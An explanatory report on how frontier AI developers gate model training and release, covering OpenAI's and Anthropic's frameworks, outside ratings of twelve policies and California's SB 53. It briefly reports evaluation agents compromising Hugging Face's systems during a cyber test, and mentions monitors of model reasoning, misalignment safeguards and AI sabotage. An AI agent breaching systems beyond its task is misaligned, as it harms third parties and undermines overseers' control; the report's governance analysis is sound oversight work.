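# Public deployment gates at frontier AI developers, and what certifying a risk threshold would mean

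## What a deployment gate is and how one works

A deployment gate is a rule under which a developer withholds an AI model from release, or restricts its release, until stated conditions are met. Developers are companies that train and release general-purpose AI models, which can write text and code and operate software for a user. Frontier developers are those whose models are near the highest level of capability so far. Most gates concern rare and very large harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make. A developer usually publishes its gates, with the related tests and safeguards, in one document called a frontier safety framework. Some companies call theirs a responsible scaling policy or a preparedness framework.

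Most gates are conditional. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank, calls this form an "if-then commitment". If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not ready. The primer's main example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may offer such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Secure storage matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. People who disagree about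 how soon such models will arrive can still agree on such a rule, since it requires little beyond testing until a model has the specified capability.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, says in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea in 2023. The developer Anthropic published the first policy, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The policy is at version 3.4 in METR's *Published company policies*. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They committed to publish protocols for evaluating their models for severe risks and for reducing those risks through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices. The deadline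 was the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. OpenAI already had a policy and cited it in a progress report before that summit (OpenAI, 2025). Four more companies joined the commitments later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies.

### Capability, safeguard and risk thresholds

Discussions of gates use "threshold" to mean three different things. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A safeguard threshold is how well the protections must work before a model with that ability may be released. A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself, defined by a severity, a probability and a period, for example "less than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people".

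Only the risk threshold is defined in terms of risk as safety engineers use the word. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. In the standard process, an organisation first decides at the planning stage how much risk it will accept, then identifies and analyses particular dangers. Risk tolerance is the most risk that a developer or a society says it will accept, and the thresholds should be derived from it.

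An invented example shows how. Suppose a developer decides that all its models together may add at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people or more. That is its risk tolerance. It gives a tenth of this allowance to the biological misuse of one new model, so the risk threshold for that model and that danger is 1 in 10,000 per year. Its analysts estimate that N people a year would try to use the model for such an attack, and that each would succeed with probability p if the model helped without restraint. The safeguards fail to stop a fraction f of them. If the numbers are small, and if people whom the safeguards stop gain nothing from the model, the chance of an attack in a given year is roughly

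N × p × f

and this product must not exceed 1 in 10,000.

If N is 50, then without safeguards (f = 1) the product stays within the limit only while p is no more than 1 in 500,000. The capability threshold belongs at that value of p, and the developer needs tests that reveal when a model has reached it. If the developer estimates from these tests that p is 1 in 1,000 for a new model, the model would carry a 5 percent risk per year without safeguards, five hundred times the limit. The safeguards may therefore let through at most one attacker in 500, which is the safeguard threshold. If red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) find that one in 100 gets through, the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is 1 in 2,000 per year. This is five times too high, so the model does not pass the gate. The developer can strengthen the safeguards or offer the model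 only to vetted customers. If vetting cuts the number of attempts from fifty to ten, the existing safeguards are just enough.

The fraction f is a share of people, not of requests. Someone who sends a thousand differently worded requests needs only one to work, so a model that refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests may still stop far fewer than 99 percent of attackers. Evidence can improve the estimates of N, p and f, but the tolerance is a decision about how much danger to accept.

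### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, step by step

Real frameworks rarely contain such a chain of numbers. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, is a good example because it describes the whole procedure, including who may overrule whom. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described a rewrite in progress. Version 2's central ratings were still in use on 5 November 2026, when OpenAI rated a specialised model "Critical" and restricted it to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

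OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. An ability becomes a Tracked Category if OpenAI can identify a plausible path from it to severe harm and can measure it. The harm must also be something nobody could have caused with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three abilities meet these tests, and each has two capability thresholds.

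| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
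| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

High means a significant increase in existing dangers, and Critical means an unprecedented kind of danger. A model rated High needs security controls against theft during development. In the biological and cyber categories, it also needs safeguards against misuse before outside customers get it. For a model rated High in cyber, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its instructions, before using it on a large scale inside the company. A High rating in self-improvement requires only the security controls.

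At the Critical level, however, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text does not define that standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the level. Astra was the first to reach it, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Critical on 1 September 2026. The test in that announcement matches the one in version 2 almost word for word, and the safeguards it describes are for Astra alone. OpenAI released Astra two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

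To rate a model, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score set in advance that indicates a threshold may be near. The testers try to draw out everything an attacker could, so they use the strongest settings, the best supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later find ways to get better performance from the same model. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group considers all the available evidence, not only the test scores. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside evaluators.

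If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI staff list the ways severe harm could occur and match each one to safeguards. For each safeguard, they choose a way to measure how well it works and a level it has to reach. To show that the safeguards protect against malicious users, OpenAI can argue that nobody can extract dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. A Safeguards Report collects this information, along with an assessment of the residual risk and any notable limitations. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes other conditions.

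The group also considers what other companies have released. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor deploys a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. This is a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer assess its own risk relative to the risk others have already created. To use the clause, OpenAI requires itself to confirm the competitor's release rigorously, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

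OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The board of directors oversees leadership, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision where necessary, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

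Compared with the invented example, the framework has detailed capability thresholds but only half of a risk threshold, because it specifies a severity without a probability or a period. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, but gives no figure to define "sufficiently". OpenAI promises an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but version 2 doesn't give any of these thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, similarly complains that the sections on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance, so that the document "isn't much of a commitment". That is a fair criticism of the release standards, but it would be too harsh on the rest of the framework, which commits OpenAI to a sequence of tests, reports and decisions that somebody could check.

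In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its severity threshold is much lower than the older document's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and it also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but again gives no figure. When introducing the new framework, OpenAI (2026) described the older document as "the foundation" of its approach.

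### Gates on training, internal use and public release

A developer can place a gate at several points in a model's life. The familiar kind controls public release. A gate on internal use controls what the developer's own staff may do with a finished or nearly finished model, and a gate on training controls whether the developer may continue making the model more capable. The earlier gates matter because some harms can occur before release. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a model with strong hacking skills can do damage from inside the laboratory. Companies place their gates differently. In December 2025, METR found that Amazon's framework had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development, while the framework of Magic, a smaller developer, had the reverse.

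OpenAI used a training gate in the summer of 2026. Agents running a cyber evaluation for the company had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach Critical. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI later reported that it restarted that run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. The company also added a gate that operates during training. Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity.

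Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework focuses on release and covers training mainly through the Critical level and the security controls. OpenAI has since moved toward gates at every stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case (an evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use). The rules to codify this were still in preparation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, assigns protections to each stage: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and defences against misuse and misalignment at scale after external deployment.

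### Publishing a rule, passing an audit, holding a certificate

When a developer publishes a gate, outsiders can see what it has promised. Checking whether the developer keeps the promise takes an audit, an outside examination of whether its claims and practices are as stated. Certification goes further, with an independent body formally stating that a product or organisation meets a specified requirement, for a specified scope and period.

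OpenAI has all of these for information security, the protection of its data and model weights. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its controls and reports audits under SOC 2, a scheme for examining such controls, and certification under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. On the danger that a model poses to the public, the framework states only that OpenAI "may" seek the views of outside experts. In November 2026 OpenAI went further, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

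Assessors of this kind don't need a pass mark to report that a safeguard failed in a certain share of attacks, or that a monitoring system does not cover what the company claims. A certifier does, and the wording "sufficiently minimize" leaves the company to set it.

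## How many developers have published a gate, and how far it binds them

By the usual count, twelve developers have published a framework. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments. Eight other organisations had also signed, but six of them had still published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not published a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a framework, but METR did not count it among the twelve because it covers AI that runs on Samsung's own devices.

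The number of developers that have published a gate depends on which companies one considers and what one accepts as a gate. A framework can describe tests and safeguards at length without committing the developer to withhold anything.

### Frameworks among the leading developers

The Seoul list dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to who builds the strongest models in late 2026. The table therefore covers the nine leading developers graded in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), plus Moonshot and Xiaomi, two Chinese companies that also have leading models. The index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts did the grading, using evidence gathered up to 3 June.

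| Developer | Signed the Seoul commitments | Framework public | Grade for safety framework, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu AI | No | D- |
| Alibaba | No | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
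| Moonshot | No | Not by December 2025 | Not graded |
| Xiaomi | No | Not by December 2025 | Not graded |

Five of the eleven developers have a public framework, and all five are American. The Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had none, and it advised Mistral to publish a full one. The evidence on Moonshot and Xiaomi is weaker because neither was on METR's list in December 2025 and the index does not cover them. A framework that either company published in 2026 would not appear in either source.

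A developer without a framework may still face checks before it releases a model. Chinese developers work under binding national laws, local rules and technical standards. The institute explained that its ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect this regulation, which is how both companies could score above an F without a document to grade. But outsiders cannot read the conditions under which either company would hold a model back.

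By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories (60 percent) had published a gate. Among the developers in the table, the share is five of eleven, because seven of METR's twelve (Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA) are not in it. The second figure is more useful for judging whether the most capable models face a published gate.

### From a document to a binding limit

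METR also recorded what each of the twelve frameworks contains. All twelve describe some kind of safeguard for deployed models. Nine define capability thresholds, the exceptions being Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. Nine also set conditions for halting deployment, with Naver replacing Magic in the group. Eight developers therefore have both elements, which is the minimum for an if-then commitment.

METR recorded whether each framework contained an element, but not how firm it was. The most detailed source on firmness is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how developers manage risk. It scores the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and gives a quotation and a reason for each score.

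The criteria come from a scheme that adapts risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries to AI. They form four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. A score of 0 means no mention, 25 means partial treatment with few details, and 50 means a structured approach with important gaps. A sentence with "we may consider" earned less than one with "we will". One researcher gave the initial scores for the first three groups, another gave them for governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

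One criterion, for instance, is whether the developer defines its risk tolerance at least in words. Meta received 75 percent because it lists, for each danger, the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. Google DeepMind received 10 percent because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase.

The next table puts the overall scores beside METR's findings.

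| Developer | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Overall score, Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
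| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

A gate also needs someone to decide whether a model may go ahead. Stelling and colleagues gave ten frameworks at least half marks for their protocols for making this decision. Six of these, from Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, earned 75 percent because they set clear criteria and specify who decides. All six developers are among the eight with both a threshold and a halting condition. The other two, Google DeepMind and xAI, did not earn 75 percent. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

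Even in these six companies, few people can say no to management. Of the twelve developers, only Anthropic had a dedicated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and deployment decisions. Only G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had a formal risk committee of managers. OpenAI scored 90 percent for its Safety Advisory Group but only 50 percent for the group's power to challenge management, because the leadership can decide without it.

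Developers' commitments to halt are weaker than METR's count of nine suggests. Stelling and colleagues looked for a clear policy of pausing development until the required safeguards work, and no framework scored above 50 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored 50 percent, but each commitment has a gap. OpenAI's halt at the Critical level does not cover withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic used firmer language about training than about deployment. Meta's threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that matches a dangerous competitor might not reach it. xAI wrote that it "may" shut a system down. The other eight frameworks scored 25 percent or less. They include those of G42, Microsoft and Amazon, which METR counts among the developers with conditions for halting deployment.

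OpenAI and Anthropic also had marginal-risk clauses. Anthropic explained in its 2025 text that if another developer had already reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small, and it might lower the safeguards it required of itself. Such a clause keeps the gate in place but lets the least careful competitor influence how strict it is.

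None of the six developers has a measurable safeguard threshold against misuse, and none scored above 10 percent on this criterion. Stelling and colleagues would accept, for example, a rule that fewer than 1 percent of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) may succeed. Several developers describe the aim in words. For this, OpenAI earned 75 percent because it set three separate goals for its safeguards, and Anthropic earned 50 percent for one of its safety levels. Protection of the model weights is a partial exception, as two developers scored above zero for a quantitative standard. One of them, Google DeepMind, ties its capability thresholds to numbered security levels from RAND, a research institute.

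None of the twelve developers states its risk tolerance as both a severity and a probability. OpenAI and xAI give only a severity, which xAI puts at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from misuse. None documents how it set the level of risk it accepts, and almost none mentions seeking outside advice on it.

Of the twelve documents, nine set capability thresholds. Eight of those also give a condition for halting deployment, and six of the eight say clearly who decides. None gives a numerical threshold, so an outsider with full access to the test results still could not tell whether a model should have passed.

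### How much the SaferAI scores show

The median score was 18 percent, and eight of the twelve frameworks scored 20 percent or less. These percentages measure how much of a demanding list each framework covers, not safety. The list comes from industries with decades of accidents to learn from. Stelling and colleagues call the list aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

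They also calculated that a framework adopting the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Each of those provisions already appeared in at least one developer's framework, which counters the complaint that the standard is impossible.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
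| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where the leading provisions, such as a risk committee, an annual external audit and a channel for staff to report violations, are mostly familiar from other industries. G42 committed to annual external audits of compliance with its framework. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, limited to whether it had followed its procedures. Seven developers, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. A company could copy these provisions without any advance in AI research. The combined score for analysing and evaluating risks is only 39 percent, and copying would help less there because nobody has written a good version of the missing parts. The 54 percent also combines promises from different firms, and no company has yet tried to carry out all of them at once.

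The study's most important limitation is that it scores documents rather than practice. A careful developer with a short framework would score lower than a careless one with a long framework. As an example of a developer not following its framework, Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had promised to share evaluation results. They also checked whether a provision was present, not whether it was any good, so a capability threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model would still earn marks.

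SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons, so readers can check the individual scores.

The scores are also out of date for at least two companies. They cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026. METR lists four further versions since then. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 came too late to be included. The study is best read as a record of what the twelve companies had promised by the end of 2025.

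### A second set of grades, from 2026

The Future of Life Institute used a looser method on newer evidence. Its staff collected public documents and sent a survey to nine companies, five of which answered. Panel members then gave each developer letter grades in the areas they knew, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Four of its 37 indicators concern safety frameworks and have nearly the same names as SaferAI's four groups of criteria, so some agreement between the two assessments is to be expected.

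SaferAI and the institute both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute puts Google DeepMind one step ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues noticed the same difference between their ratings and earlier ones, and attributed it to their own narrow focus on explicit commitments. Google DeepMind's text relies on phrases such as "if deemed necessary", while Meta commits more definitely to modelling threats and monitoring deployed models. The other ratings are based on broader evidence, such as published safety research. A one-point difference in the SaferAI score is too small to mean much because many of the 65 scores rest on judgment.

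The disagreement over xAI is larger. METR counts xAI's framework among those with conditions for halting deployment, and SaferAI placed it in the top four on halting development. According to the institute, xAI has no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment, so the thresholds are "effectively non-binding". All three may be right about the text, which names thresholds but describes a shutdown only as something xAI may do.

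The grades also show that a framework can improve while binding its developer less. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for their frameworks. By the summer, Anthropic had risen to a B-, OpenAI still had a C+ and Google DeepMind had fallen to a C. The panel rewarded the detail in Anthropic's framework, which was still the most detailed of the nine. Yet the institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse the weakening of its pause commitments in version 3.0. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors.

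Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and member of the panel, drew a harsher conclusion in his comment on the Future of Life Institute results, saying that companies were now planning to release systems even where this was demonstrably unsafe. The weakened pledges give him some support, but weakening a pledge to pause is different from planning to release an unsafe model. OpenAI held back training runs later that summer, after the index's evidence cutoff. A company may do more or less than its documents commit it to, which is a reason not to infer its intentions from the documents alone.

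### What the law now requires

Until 2026, a developer that broke its own framework risked little beyond damage to its reputation. California changed this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and whose main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

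The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the law's two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework. A company with one of the strongest models in the world may therefore have no duty to publish a gate, if it earns too little or trains with less computing power.

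The statute, as METR quotes it, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework covers ten subjects, and the developer must update it every year and report major changes within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. One of the subjects is how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* describes such a risk as one involving death or serious injury for about 50 or more people, or over $1 billion in damage. The developer also sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

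The words "comply with" turn a company's voluntary promises into legal duties, whatever those promises are. The law does not set risk thresholds or specify how strong a safeguard must be. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a framework. Members of the public cannot sue over a broken framework. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework. It is much harder to show that a company failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk than that it broke a promise to keep its jailbreak rate below 1 percent.

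Companies have responded by writing separate compliance documents. Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, just before the law took effect, and OpenAI followed with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Stelling and colleagues judged Anthropic's voluntary policy more comprehensive than its compliance framework. If a court treated only the compliance document as the framework that the law protects, a promise made only in the voluntary policy would remain voluntary.

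Other states are following. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws by their shared focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, though they differ on outside audits. Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish and implement safety frameworks, even as the federal government opposes state regulation.

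The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a provider can show that it complies by signing the code of practice. Signatories must supply a framework to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. The code's requirements are more specific than California's. As METR quotes it, signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. The code therefore requires capability thresholds but leaves risk estimates optional. California makes the frameworks public, whereas the code sends them to a regulator, so the AI Office may hold gates that no public tally includes.

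### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 seems to have led developers to write longer frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some still lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The timing makes the laws a likely cause of the added detail, though competition and earlier criticism may have contributed. All five companies had a framework before SB 53 existed, so within this group the law has not increased the number of companies with one.

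Compliance is harder to judge. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025) objected that the law had no systematic way to verify whether companies follow their frameworks. The advocacy group expected enforcement to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's whistleblower protections, incident reports and confidential summaries do give the state information it did not have before. They can reveal a disaster or a serious breach, but they are much less likely to reveal that a company quietly skipped a test in its own framework.

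*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and co-authors, takes a more favourable view. It was published on 10 November 2026, a little over a year after Newsom signed the law. They say SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The law is partly meant to produce evidence that helps lawmakers avoid both fixing bad rules in place by acting too early and waiting until it is too late. They regard it as a first step, and argue that California still has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law, so they are not wholly detached from the system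 they assess.

According to the report, California has yet to decide basic matters such as which companies the law should cover, how to sort information about incidents, and how much detail a framework needs. A strict standard for detail could require the missing safeguard thresholds, but most of the wording that SaferAI marked down in 2025 would probably satisfy a lenient one.

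## Why developers keep thresholds vague, revisable or secret

Supporters of leaving developers some discretion argue that nobody can yet measure a dangerous capability precisely, so a threshold fixed today may be wrong by the time a model reaches it. A company bound to a wrong threshold will either hold back a harmless model or release a dangerous one that happens to pass. If the company stops while less careful competitors continue, they say, the technology will be developed anyway and the company will have lost its influence over how. Publishing every detail of the tests would also help the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

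Anthropic has given versions of all these reasons in its documents. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, gives a different reason. He argues that security comes from broad access to AI rather than from barriers, according to TechCentral. Outsiders can also infer a fear of legal liability from how companies arrange their documents, but Anthropic did not mention it when explaining its changes.

### What Anthropic promised and what it withdrew

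Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the baseline for every model. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 for more dangerous abilities, but had barely defined that level.

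Anthropic would treat a model as above a threshold unless staff could show that it was well below. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable as that one until the security safeguards were in place.

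Version 3.0 replaced much of this on 24 February 2026. The table draws mainly on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, in which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, compare the two texts.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Withdraw the model or pause training | No general commitment to pause |
| Safeguards for more capable models | A higher level, ASL-4, still largely undefined | Recommendations for the whole industry; Anthropic itself commits to keeping ASL-3 |
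| Security against theft by states | A requirement at the highest threshold for AI research | An industry-wide recommendation |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, with a written case for acceptable risk at the lower one | One threshold, at the higher level, with no such commitment |
| Dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; AI research |
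| Reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when a model comes out | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models too, and a Roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The Risk Reports are a real addition because Anthropic must use them to assess the overall risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic publicly grades its progress on the Roadmap's goals, but missing one does not require the company to hold back a model.

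Anthropic (2026) said that its old policy had partly worked. Staff had built better filters against weapons-related requests because they needed to meet ASL-3, and other companies had adopted similar frameworks. But it said three problems had combined: the capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than expected, American politics had moved away from regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the higher safeguards. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

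Critics accepted Anthropic's candour about the change more readily than the change itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. But he thought breaking a commitment openly showed more integrity than breaking it silently later. Williams and Freund began with a negative view and ended with a fairly positive one, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still concluded that the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

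Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but did not require it to. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, demand an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose where it has cut material from a public report. It also narrows who is entitled to the full text, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, according to Anthropic's log of changes.

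Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed the most. In version 2.2 of its policy, the threshold was two years of normal growth in effective training compute within a single year. Effective compute also counts gains in efficiency. Anthropic estimated normal growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. In version 3.0, Anthropic described the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. It was unclear whether this meant twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic chose progress in version 3.1.

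Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if progress becomes twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. AI tools that only keep progress steady while other sources of progress run out do not meet this test. A model also crosses the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

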